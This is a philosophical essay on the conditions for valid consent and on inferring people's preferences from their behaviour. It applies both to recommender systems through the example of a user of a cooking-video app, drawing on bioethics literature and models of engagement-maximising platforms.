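# Valid consent, practical reasoning and AI systems that act on what users do

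## What valid consent requires

To consent is to permit someone to do something they would otherwise have a duty not to do. A patient who agrees to an operation, for example, permits the surgeon to make a cut that would otherwise wrong her. Philosophers and lawyers developed most of the theory of consent for medical care and research on human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how the doctrine became dominant in both fields during the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to the experiments of Nazi doctors, made the research subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

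The theory is now also relevant to software. Recommender systems, which select and rank items for each user, usually predict what a person wants from their past behaviour, and other AI systems infer people's wishes in similar ways. These systems use behaviour as evidence of what people want, and they also change that behaviour.

Suppose that Ines installs an app that shows short cooking videos, taps "I agree" without reading the terms, and looks up a recipe. The app logs how long she spends on each video. One evening she watches a video of a collapsing wedding cake twice. The ranking software uses viewing time as evidence of interest, so it shows her more videos like that one. By spring she spends an hour after dinner watching them and no longer cooks from the app, so the system has also changed what she does. During the same months, the company tests several versions of the ranking on different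 groups of users, including Ines, to find out which version keeps people watching longest. She never objects to any of this, but that does not establish that she consented to it, or that she chose to spend the hour after dinner this way.

### What consent does

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defines valid consent as consent that succeeds in releasing someone from a duty. A person's consent is therefore invalid if she signs a form but the other party remains bound by the same duty. Consent also has a fixed structure, in which one party permits another to do a certain act under a certain description. Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, give the example of a doctor who spots what looks like an early skin cancer on a patient's neck. If she freezes it off without asking, she trespasses on the patient's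 body, however good her diagnosis, but the same procedure violates no right if she first explains it and the patient agrees.

Consent works by lifting a duty, so it matters only where there is a duty to lift. A doctor who examines a patient's testicles for cancer without permission commits a serious wrong, but one who looks hard at a mole on the patient's cheek from across the desk, also checking for cancer, probably does nothing wrong. So before asking whether the users of an AI system have consented, we have to identify which duty someone would breach without their consent.

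The company might owe Ines at least three duties. The first is a duty not to collect or pass on a record of what she watches. A grocer who remembers what regular customers buy seems not to need their permission, but a firm that keeps such records for years and sells them is harder to excuse. The second is a duty not to experiment on her. Medical research treats this duty as strict, though United States regulations let review boards waive consent for much minimal-risk research, and a comparison of two rankings might qualify. The third, a duty not to interfere with her decisions, is the least clear. Editors arrange cookbooks without asking readers, and public authorities redesign roads and run health campaigns without each citizen's agreement. Anyone who holds that ranking videos requires consent has to explain how its effect on Ines differs from that of a good shop window.

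The duty falls on people. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that AI systems are not moral agents and cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, but that designers and operators have a duty to make these systems as they ought to be. So when Ines taps "I agree", the company is the B she permits to do something.

### Capacity, voluntariness, scope and withdrawal

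The usual list of conditions comes from medical ethics. Faden and Beauchamp, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), report five elements on which the literature largely agrees: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, and the consent itself. A. John Simmons's entry *Consent* (1998) in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a limit on what consent can cover. Most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however freely and knowingly someone made it.

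Capacity (the "competence" of the older lists) is the mental ability to understand a decision, weigh it and communicate a choice. Someone with dementia may lack the capacity to consent to a particular operation because she cannot remember what the doctor told her about the risks. How much capacity a person needs varies with the decision; Dougherty remarks that tattoos and roller coasters call for different degrees of sobriety. Nobody is to blame when a young child lacks capacity, but sometimes the party who wants the consent has caused the lack. In one of Dougherty's cases, a physician gives a patient a sedative for anxiety, knowing that it dulls people's concern about risk, and then proposes an operation. Ines easily meets the capacity condition, but her nine-year-old, who borrows the phone, does not, and the app shows them both the same button.

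Valid consent must be voluntary, meaning that the decision is free enough from control by others. The most obvious threat to voluntariness is coercion, which is getting someone to choose something by threatening that refusal will leave them worse off than they are entitled to be. Enoch (2024) gives a simple example in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, in which Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy unless Goodguy pays him. Goodguy agrees and pays, but his consent is invalid. The threat may also come from a third party. If a surgeon watches a patient sign a consent form while someone else holds a gun to the patient's head, the surgeon does not have permission to operate.

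Having no decent alternative differs from being coerced. A rich patient who will die unless she takes a very unpleasant drug still consents to taking it, and it would be absurd to withhold it because she had no choice. That makes it hard to argue that a poor patient cannot consent to a risky trial merely because the trial is his only way to get the medicine. Some philosophers reply that what matters is whether the offer itself unfairly narrows a person's options. Threats and offers become harder to tell apart when a company charges people who refuse.

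Manipulation also threatens voluntariness. It influences a person by some means other than giving them reasons to weigh, and accounts differ on which means count. For example, a doctor might begin and end a grim prognosis with hopeful news so that it sounds better than it is. Bioethicists have not settled whether something this mild invalidates consent. Part of the difficulty is that control comes in degrees. Bromwich and Millum observe that a mugger who threatens to kill his victim controls her more than one who threatens to tweak her nose, but they deliberately leave open how much control invalidates consent.

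The scope of consent is what the person has permitted. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, hold that consent extends only as far as the two parties' shared understanding of the act. A patient who lets a doctor draw his blood has permitted a needle in the arm but not a hug. They test the idea on Vincent, who agrees to "a needle" for a muscle biopsy while picturing the thin kind used for blood samples. The biopsy needle is far larger, and he would have refused if he had seen it. They still lean towards saying that he understood the proposal, because he would accept that the larger one is a medical needle. His consent would not have covered a gramophone needle, although that is also called a needle.

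Vague descriptions make the scope of consent harder to determine. In Dougherty's example, Cameron lets Taylor do something to her as a surprise. If Taylor punches her, Cameron can fairly complain that she never agreed to that, because both of them had some ordinary range of surprises in mind. Similarly, a clause in an app's terms about using viewing data "to improve your experience" covers the sort of thing that users and the company could both be expected to have in mind, perhaps a better list of soups. Testing which ranking keeps Ines from putting the phone down may be closer to the gramophone needle.

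Consent also lapses when the person withdraws it. If a patient agrees to an operation five times and then says no, the refusal stands. Participants in research may leave at any point, and many writers think they cannot waive this right in advance, because others could then hold them to an experiment against their present will, which would put them under those people's arbitrary control. A valid refusal requires less than valid consent does. In Dougherty's example, a patient is too drunk to consent validly to an anti-nausea drug, but medical staff still may not force the patient to swallow it. So if Ines switches off personalised ranking with only a dim idea of what it is, the company cannot disregard her refusal as uninformed. It is less clear what she gets back, since closing the account may stop the logging but will not remove her taste for collapsing cakes.

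### Must the person understand?

Information is the disputed condition, and the dispute matters in practice because people take in so little of what they are told. In 2001 Joffe and colleagues surveyed American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials. Of these, 29 per cent wrongly agreed that the trial's treatment had already been proven the best for their type of cancer, and a further 40 per cent were unsure. About 64 per cent did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard care. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), start from these figures and ask whether such people gave valid consent.

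Disclosure is what the party asking for consent tells the person, and understanding is what the person grasps. On the standard view, these must match. A researcher has to disclose certain facts because valid consent requires the participant to understand them. The main codes of research ethics read this way. The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences list 26 items that researchers must explain to every participant and nine more for particular contexts, and they require researchers to make sure that the participant has adequately understood.

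The philosophical case for requiring understanding rests on autonomy, which means governing one's conduct by one's own aims and reasons. For Faden and Beauchamp, informed consent is one kind of autonomous action. A person gives it when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. A patient who submits to the doctor's orders as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal has assented, but he has authorised nothing because he has drawn on no authority of his own. Beauchamp took the same view in his later work with James Childress. Strictly, this argument makes understanding necessary and disclosure only a means to it, so a physician about to undergo a procedure she knows well can give informed consent without being told anything.

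Bromwich and Millum challenge the link between the two conditions with two imagined consent meetings. A drug has four risks, A, B, C and D. One researcher knows only of A and B, describes both, and says there may be others not yet known. Another researcher knows of A, B and C, but says exactly the same thing, leaving out C. Both participants understand every word, and both agree. The participant who met the honest researcher seems to have given valid consent, and the one who met the secretive researcher does not. Since both participants understand exactly the same things, the difference must lie in what the researchers did.

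A defender of the standard view can amend it to require that participants understand every relevant fact the researcher knows. This yields the right verdicts, but the original rationale doesn't support the amendment. If understanding matters because it lets a person protect her interests or decide by her own values, a risk the researcher doesn't know about is as bad for her as one the researcher conceals. The rationale therefore gives no reason for what she must understand to depend on what the researcher knows.

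Bromwich and Millum conclude that disclosure and understanding serve different purposes. Disclosure prevents researchers from illegitimately controlling a person's decision by withholding facts that would sway it. In their 2021 version, the researcher must disclose any information that she knows, has reason to think is relevant to this person's decision, and judges that the person would reasonably expect to hear. A researcher can breach this requirement without bad intent. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients and left out the word "cancer", partly to avoid alarming them. The researchers' expectation that the word would cause alarm is good evidence that the patients would have found it relevant. The person needs to understand only enough for her act to count as consent to what is proposed: that she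 is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is permitting. She need not understand the risks or the purpose.

Dougherty agrees that the conduct of the party asking for consent can make it invalid, but doubts that control is the reason. A researcher who hands out no information sheets because she believes nobody reads them fails the participants without controlling or defrauding them. Dougherty argues that the asker has a duty to put the other person in a good enough position to decide, and cannot rely on consent that results from breaching that duty. This account explains why consent is invalid in the cases of the concealed risk, the sedative and the threat.

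Dougherty also requires that the person consenting have some understanding of the major risks, the benefits and the other options, a condition that Bromwich and Millum reject. In Dougherty's example, a refugee is trapped under a shelled building. A medic could pull him out at once, with a 50 per cent risk of paralysis; wait for engineers, with a 10 per cent chance that the shelter collapses and kills him first; or prop up the structure with a beam that will crush his foot. They share no language, so the medic proposes by gestures to pull him out, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up. The medic has disclosed all that anyone could, and the refugee knows roughly what act he is agreeing to. Dougherty argues that the thumbs-up still does not justify moving him, because he knows nothing of the risk of paralysis or the alternatives. On this view, understanding is necessary in its own right, whether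 or not anyone is at fault for the lack of it.

Bromwich and Millum could reply to this. In their example, a man called Billy stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial of brain implants. They agree that it may be wrong to enrol him, but because of a professional duty to promote good decisions, which grows with the stakes and is separate from the validity of his consent. They could likewise say that the medic has permission but should still think twice about using it. Both sides would want the medic to attend to the refugee's interests. They disagree about whether a badly informed yes releases the medic from the duty not to move him. Bromwich and Millum could say that it does, while leaving his other duties in place. Dougherty's view is more plausible here. If a thumbs-up given in total ignorance of a one-in-two chance of paralysis waived the refugee's right, he could not justifiably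 complain afterwards that he had been moved without permission, and that is hard to believe.

On Faden and Beauchamp's account, Ines has not authorised what the terms describe, because she did not read them and has no substantial understanding of what they say. She may have given what Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, meaning consent that satisfies an institution's rules, and a court might hold her to it, but they insist that this is different from authorisation. The company's best argument on their account is that people may knowingly let someone else make all their decisions about a matter, as a patient may authorise a physician to make all the choices about treatment. This argument would apply to Ines only if she knew she was doing that.

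Bromwich and Millum's view is at first more favourable to the company. They describe Dawn, who wants to join an asthma study that pays up to $260. She spends two minutes on the consent form, goes back to watching daytime television and signs at her next appointment. Her consent may be valid even if her decision was a poor one, because the form was easy to read and the investigator was ready to answer questions, which gave her a fair opportunity to understand. But providing that opportunity can take more than a disclosure. In another of their examples, Dr Singh learns at a conference that participants commonly mistake research for treatment designed to benefit them, yet she continues to enrol patients as before. She then fails in her duty of disclosure, because she has reason to know that patients misunderstand her explanations. Millum and Bromwich also complain that medical consent forms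 have come to resemble online terms and conditions, which people expect to sign without reading. A company that logs viewing time can check, to the second, how long Ines had the terms on her screen.

Dougherty would hold people responsible for not reading terms of reasonable length, since someone who chooses not to learn a fact cannot complain that nobody told her. But on Dougherty's view, people cannot take responsibility for their ignorance of some facts, including the existence and rough size of a serious risk. Leaving the terms unread therefore probably does not undermine Ines's consent when only soup recipes are involved, but it probably would if the terms also let the company pass her eating habits to an insurer.

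The three accounts differ less over the ranking tests than one might expect. Even under Millum and Bromwich's minimal requirement, a person must understand what she is permitting. If asked, Ines would have said she was agreeing to use an app with cooking videos. Unless the ordinary meaning of that includes experiments on what keeps her watching, she has not consented to them on any of the three accounts.

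### Why require consent at all

How much it matters that Ines didn't read the terms depends partly on what consent is for. The simplest rationale is that consent protects people. They usually know their own good better than others do and care about it more, and a right to refuse shields them from careless doctors and overzealous researchers. But this argument is weaker when someone else knows better. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion may die as a result. If the purpose of consent were to protect health, doctors should give her the transfusion, but both law and medical ethics forbid it.

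Respect for autonomy explains that case, which is one reason it became the leading justification in the 1970s. Enoch grounds the moral importance of consent in the value of autonomy, holding that a life is in one respect better if it is autonomous. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several objections. Autonomy does not give people a say over everything that affects them. A patient who badly wants the next available kidney still has to wait her turn. If that is because she has no right to the kidney, then perhaps rights provide the explanation and the appeal to autonomy adds nothing. Some gross violations of consent also do not thwart anyone's agency. A surgeon who performs an experimental procedure on an anaesthetised patient without her consent does not interfere with her actions, since she is not performing any.

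In a more damaging case, a man refuses a safe and urgent operation because he misunderstands a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal is uninformed, so on the usual account it is not autonomous. Yet it would be wrong for doctors to strap him to the bed and operate. One reply uses the distinction in Enoch's *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) between two concerns, both called autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over some domain, which a person can have while ill-informed or foolish. Non-alienation is, roughly, living in keeping with one's own deepest commitments. Strapping the man down violates his sovereignty even though he is confused. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves autonomy unable to explain why his body falls within the domain over which he has the final say.

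Others think consent requirements serve to prevent abuse, such as assault, deceit and coercion. This rationale fits well with Bromwich and Millum's account of disclosure, but it has difficulty explaining what is wrong when consent fails innocently. Suppose a doctor gives an excellent explanation, the patient still misunderstands a crucial risk, and the doctor notices. She should try again, although nobody has deceived or bullied anyone. Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, object to the autonomy model because requiring substantial understanding bars people from studies they would like to join, even when joining with less understanding would probably suit their preferences. Richard Healey thinks the emphasis on controlling who may do what is too narrow, and finds part of the value of consent in the relationships it makes possible.

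These rationales have different implications for the cooking app. If consent serves only to protect people from harm, a company that could show its rankings did Ines no harm would have little need to ask her. If consent serves to prevent abuse, honest and readable terms would mostly be enough. Only something like autonomy, or the related idea that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control, explains why she should have a say in what the app does to her evenings even if they turn out well.

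### Consenting and choosing for oneself

A person can make a choice that is thoroughly her own without giving valid consent to anything. For example, Ines, who is training as a pastry cook, might decide to spend an hour each evening studying how cakes fail. Her choice serves a purpose she has examined and stands by, but it does not permit a company that records those evenings to sell the record. Faden and Beauchamp argue that understanding, intention and freedom from control are enough to make an act autonomous, but that an autonomous act may or may not authorise somebody.

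They also describe how a person can autonomously authorise something without meeting the rules for legally effective consent. Carol, who is nineteen, gives a kidney to her injured twin after years of thinking about what she would do in that situation. She authorises the operation as autonomously as anyone could, but her consent is not legally effective because the age of consent to surgery in her state is twenty-one.

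Consent can also be valid when the desire behind it may not be the person's own. Suppose a man gets a tattoo because every man in his family has one. He has never asked himself whether he wants it, and if he did, he might find that he doesn't. Laitinen and Sahlgren note that Kant saw blind obedience to tradition as a way of being governed by something other than oneself, and other accounts of when a desire is a person's own would give other reasons to doubt that this one is his. But the man is sober, he knows what a tattoo is and that it lasts, and nobody has threatened or deceived him, so the tattooist does him no wrong by going ahead. In Enoch's terms, the man has exercised his sovereignty but may still be alienated.

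The two questions therefore need separate answers for software that serves people by watching them. Ines's choice of a video, even a wholehearted one, is no evidence that she permitted anyone to use that choice. If she did give permission, her choices may still not show what she cares about, although anyone who infers preferences from behaviour has to assume that they do.

Practical reasoning connects the two. It means working out what to do by weighing reasons, and acting on the result. When a friend tells Ines that the disaster videos are a waste of time, she can consider the remark and decide for herself whether to act on it. Influence that bypasses practical reasoning works whether or not she would count it as a reason, so whoever arranges it settles what she does without having to persuade her. Bromwich and Millum hold that a manipulator who does this has usurped her role as agent. Since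 voluntariness is freedom from that kind of control, consent obtained this way looks less than voluntary, and the choice looks less than hers. The argument is incomplete, because a lot of harmless influence also bypasses reasoning, such as the smell of bread outside a bakery, and most people accept nudges that promote public health. Bypassing reasoning seems to undermine voluntariness only when the influence is strong enough, or when someone designs it to get a result that the person's own weighing would not have produced. In the cooking app, the next cake starts to fall before Ines has decided whether to watch it. How far this controls her depends largely on how often she would have stopped if the app had waited for her to press a button, which the company can measure.

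## The proposal to read what people want from what they choose

The practice of inferring what people want from what they do comes from economics. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that relied only on observable purchases and assumed nothing about the satisfaction that goods give the buyer. Economists now use the term "revealed preference" for a ranking of options that an observer attributes to a person based on her choices.

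### The weak axiom

Choices can reveal a ranking only if they are consistent with one another. Samuelson's weak axiom states a minimal form of consistency. If a person chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a canteen offers lentil soup and risotto on Monday, and Ines takes the soup. On Tuesday it offers soup, risotto and an omelette. If she takes the risotto, she violates the axiom, because the soup is still available. She satisfies it if she takes the soup again or the omelette, because neither choice ranks risotto above soup.

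When someone's choices from every menu of two or three dishes obey the axiom, they fit a single ranking from best to worst. An economist can then give each dish a number, called its utility, such that the person always chooses the available dish with the highest number. The numbers add no information to the ranking, but they let a computer serve the person by making a number as large as possible.

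An economist could explain away the risotto by saying that soup on a cold Monday and soup on a warm Tuesday are different options. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that if the description of an option includes every feature of the occasion, each option comes up only once, and past choices offer no guidance about the next one. Anyone who uses the axiom therefore has to decide which differences between occasions count.

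Bernheim and Rangel also separate two reasons for judging people's welfare by their choices. One is that choices are evidence of what a person really wants, in which case revealed preference may be wrong about a particular person or occasion. The other is that choices deserve respect simply because they are choices, which is closer to a principle about who should decide.

### How machine learning took it over

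*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how machine learning mostly adopted the first view. The clearest case is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores situations and actions, and the program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its standard form, in which the observed behaviour is assumed to be optimal and the task is to find the reward function it optimises.

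A kitchen robot might watch Ines cook. She usually takes the shortest path to the sink, but goes the long way round the table when the cat is asleep on the floor. A reward for speed with a penalty for stepping near the cat fits this behaviour, while a reward for speed alone does not. The robot can use that first reward when it carries the plates.

People are less consistent than this, so most such systems assume that choices are noisy. A person may choose any option, but the more she values one, the more likely she is to choose it. For two options, a common version of this assumption gives the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

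P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(y) − u(x)))

u(x) is the utility of x, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose soup has utility 2 for Ines and risotto 1. Then u(y) − u(x) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that she takes the soup is 1/1.37, or about 73 per cent. A learning system runs this calculation backwards, so if Ines takes the soup on 73 of the 100 days when the canteen offers both, the system infers that soup is one unit better. Developers of chatbots fit the same model to people's comparisons of two answers. Under this model, Ines's choice of risotto on Tuesday no longer counts against the proposal, because Tuesday is just one of the other 27 days. This makes the proposal more realistic but also harder to refute.

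Research on recommender systems relies on a looser version of the same idea. Many papers define the task as finding the items a user is most likely to engage with, and assume she finds those items the most rewarding. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), researchers still mostly evaluate such systems with measures like click-through rates, treating behaviour as the ground truth about satisfaction.

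### The case for trusting choices

Choices draw on knowledge that nobody else has. Ines knows that her oven runs hot, that her child will not eat aubergine and that she can't stand a certain presenter. All of this affects which recipe she opens. A system that learns from her choices benefits from what she knows without asking her about it or even understanding it.

Choices also require people to give something up. If a survey asks Ines whether she would like more documentaries about soil, she may say yes because she feels she ought to want them. Saying yes commits her to nothing, whereas watching one takes forty minutes. If her answer and her viewing conflict, it is reasonable to doubt the answer first.

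The moral argument is that deferring to choices avoids paternalism, which means overriding people's decisions for their own good. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, notes that most economists subscribe to an anti-paternalist ideal. A company that ignored what Ines watches would have to rely on something else, most likely somebody's opinion about what people like her should watch. She would have good reason to resent that even if the opinion were sound.

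The proposal also has practical advantages. Gabriel (2020) observes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that a system that goes by revealed preferences uses data it can get, can respond to events as they happen, and can learn to avoid things that no one wants.

The proposal does not require people to choose well every time. Oliboni (2026), in *Revealed Preference is a Very Strong Normative Prior*, recalls once thinking economists naive for deferring to people who smoke, gamble and eat at McDonald's, but now argues that both philosophers and economists underrate how strong a presumption choices create. A presumption can survive many counterexamples, because its defender has to show only that outsiders who override people's choices would usually do worse. That is easy to believe when people are choosing soup, but harder to believe when the outsider has designed the options and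 profits from what people choose.

### Many wants fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning cannot identify a single reward function from behaviour alone, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell describe the full set of reward functions that make a given way of behaving optimal. The set always includes the function that gives zero to everything, since every way of behaving is then equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give another example, in which a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. Her purchases could mean that she values an apple more than an orange, but they fit equally well with a utility function that assigns one to exactly this sequence of purchases and zero to everything else. A shop could not use that function to decide what to offer her next.

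Noise in people's choices adds a further ambiguity. The general form of the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the difference in utility by a number, usually written β, that represents how reliably the person chooses what she values. When Ines takes the soup 73 per cent of the time, β could be 1 and the soup one unit better. β could also be 0.5 and the soup two units better, in which case she cares more but chooses less reliably. Or β could be −1 and the soup one unit worse, in which case she tends to choose what she likes less.

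Nobody seriously believes that last story about Ines and soup, but the record of her lunches is consistent with it, so ruling it out requires an assumption about people. A milder version is much easier to believe. Someone who watches falling cakes for an hour may love them, or may care little for them and keep watching anyway. The viewing record alone isn't enough to tell which is true, because the answer depends on how reliably her viewing follows what she values.

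More data of the same kind does not help, because even an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour may be unable to identify the reward, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell observed in 1998. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found that, when the noise has a known form, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing an agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of patience. A platform can easily vary the environment, but doing so amounts to experimenting on its users.

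Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. A system that assumed this would treat some odd choices as shortcuts or mistakes and give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. Ines's search for a soup recipe on Sunday morning would then count for more than the cake that started by itself on Tuesday night. This seems a better assumption than the usual one, but it departs from the original proposal because the system no longer treats all her choices as equally informative.

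### Beliefs, commitments and reasons

Someone whose choices are perfectly consistent may still not be choosing what she wants. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed. If Ines opens a video because the title promises a bread recipe, and it turns out to be an advertisement for flour, her click shows that she wanted the recipe, not the advertisement. Hausman accepts that preferences can be evidence of what is good for people, but only when those people are well informed, competent to judge, and concerned with their own good.

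That last condition often fails. The economist Amartya Sen, a leading critic of revealed preference since the 1970s, pointed out that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing something they know to be worse for themselves because they think they should. Ines might watch all eleven minutes of her nephew's video on boiling eggs because she promised to. The app would log the time as an engagement signal (behaviour that a platform records as a sign of interest) and might recommend more videos about eggs.

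Sen also showed that sensible people break the weak axiom. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the bowl and politely takes nothing. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. She breaks the axiom by choosing nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. Her choices are still sensible, because it is rude to take the last apple but not to take one of two. An economist can restore consistency by listing "the last apple" as a separate option, but only after learning why she left it.

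Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that a preference, in the economist's sense, only ranks two options. The ranking might represent a tendency to choose one of them, a liking for it, or a considered judgement in its favour, but it doesn't show why the person ranks them that way. Yet people usually work out their preferences from reasons, using concepts such as health, beauty or honesty. A system that has only the ranking will struggle with unfamiliar cases. If Ines chooses lentils over beef, the system needs information about whether she is concerned about cost, her heart or the welfare of cows before it can give her useful advice about chicken.

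People sometimes have no complete ranking of their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. She still has to choose, and an observer who assumes that every choice expresses a ranking will record one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages instead. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs those evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then decides. This process is close to practical reasoning, whereas revealed preference covers only the final decision.

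### Why such preferences should have authority

Even if a system could solve all these problems of inference, Gabriel gives three reasons to doubt that it should act on what it finds. First, people have preferences for things that harm them. They may not foresee the harm, may be addicted, or may give far too much weight to the next few minutes. Second, people have preferences about how others should live, including whom they should sleep with, and some want others to suffer. A system that served these preferences without question would restrict or injure third parties. Third, people adapt to deprivation. Gabriel cites Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities and little hope may be more easily reconciled to having less. An assistant that learned from such a person's choices might infer that she is content with very little.

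The third problem is the hardest for the anti-paternalist. Ignorance or haste can often explain harmful choices, and harm to others is a familiar limit on freedom. But a woman who has adapted to deprivation may be well informed, calm and entirely consistent, and deferring to her choices preserves the conditions that shaped them. Gabriel also notes that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people actually face, so it offers little help in emergencies, where a mistake may matter most.

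These doubts apply directly to how researchers justify recommender systems. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, describe the dominant justification, which is that the system estimates a user's preferences and makes the user better off by recommending items that satisfy them. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories contradicted by decades of work in the behavioural sciences and philosophy. If a developer answers that the software only predicts clicks, then even very accurate predictions are no evidence that it benefits anyone, and the developer can no longer justify it in the usual way.

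Anti-paternalism also supports less than it seems to. It is a good reason to let Ines choose her own videos, but when a company infers what she would choose and acts on the inference, the company is choosing, however closely it has watched her. This is true even if it shows her the same video she would have chosen.

### Users who watch more than they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a well-meaning platform that tries to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who finds that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

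In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive side that reacts only to the item in front of her and a forward-looking side whose judgement counts as her real preference. After each item, she continues to the next on impulse with probability p. Otherwise, her forward-looking side decides whether to leave. The researchers call p the "moreishness" of the content.

Suppose, to simplify, that impulse alone determines when a session ends, and that each item takes time that would be worth 1 to the user if she spent it on something else. She then watches 1/(1 − p) items on average, which is 2 items when p is 0.5 and 10 when p is 0.9. In the first feed, p is 0.5 and each item is worth 3 to her, so her net gain is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. In the second feed, p is 0.9 and each item is worth only 0.5, so she ends up with 10 × (0.5 − 1) = −5. She would have been better off avoiding the second feed,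 but she watches five times as much on it, so a platform that selects feeds by viewing time will choose it.

In the full model, the forward-looking side also decides whether to visit at all, so someone who expected to lose 5 would not open the app. This side has its own probability, q, of still wanting more after each item. While its interest lasts, each item is worth v on average and costs W in time. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to her, but she can leave only when impulse lets her. If she visits, her expected net benefit is

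(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and she watches 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items on average. Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and suppose that the platform makes its content steadily more moreish:

| Chance that impulse carries her on (p) | Average items per session | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The user's viewing triples while her benefit shrinks to nothing, and the platform's figures only improve until she deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever content varies only in moreishness (how strongly it draws people to keep watching), the content that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit.

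Users can also benefit more from longer sessions. Suppose that p stays at 0 and the platform finds videos that hold the user's considered interest for longer, raising q from 1/2 to 2/3. The average session grows from 2 items to 3, as in the table, but her benefit rises from 4 to 6 instead of falling from 4 to 3.

Engagement can therefore be a good measure under this model. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising it serves users almost as well as possible when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They also show that maximising engagement can serve users badly without any extra impulse, when content holds people's interest for longer but is worth less per item. This can happen if a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one. A platform needs evidence beyond engagement to find out which situation it is in. For example, it could ask users how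 long they had meant to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed.

This result is mathematical, and field experiments are needed to show whether real feeds resemble the second feed. But in the model, even a sincere company harms its users by giving them what they watch, because it mistakes impulse for preference. This undermines a common defence of engagement ranking, that only a greedy or careless company would harm its users this way.

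### What it costs users to correct the system

Users can change what the system learns by changing what they do. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how much this demands of them. In Shirali's model, a user's forward-looking side decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive side determines for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and learns what kind of user she is from which items she accepts. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer.

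To get calm music, she has to turn down the singer often enough that recommending calm music leads to more listening on average. Suppose she would listen to ten songs on average when she accepts the singer and four when she accepts calm music. If she always accepts calm music, she must accept the singer less than 40 per cent of the time, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. She likes the singer, so each refusal means less enjoyment now, and the only benefit is in later recommendations. This can be harder if most other listeners want the singer, because the algorithm will start by predicting that she does too.

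Shirali proves that steering the algorithm is worth the effort only for users who look further into the future than a critical horizon. These users can steer it towards what they want, while the algorithm in effect steers the rest towards its own objective. The horizon can be long, and the people who most need to correct the system are presumably those who find it hard to look past the next item. If users can make a slightly tiresome extra click to signal that they do not want something, the horizon becomes much shorter.

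The result weakens the argument that users who dislike their recommendations would stop watching. Many may dislike them but keep watching because each refusal would mean giving up too much. A patient, by contrast, can decline an operation without first turning down several treatments she wants in order to show the surgeon her preference.

### Respecting choice when choices conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the forward-looking side represents the real person, which economists dispute. Thoma discusses the economist Robert Sugden's objection to theories that posit a rational agent inside each of us, with hidden preferences that our actual choices distort. If nobody can observe this inner agent, an economist who claims to serve its preferences may actually be practising paternalism.

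One response is to ask what a person would choose if she were informed and reasoning well. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) defends this approach against several objections, including the one about inner agents. Gabriel is less satisfied with it, because an informed and logical person can still want to harm herself or others, and because somebody has to supply the corrections that turn her actual preferences into informed ones.

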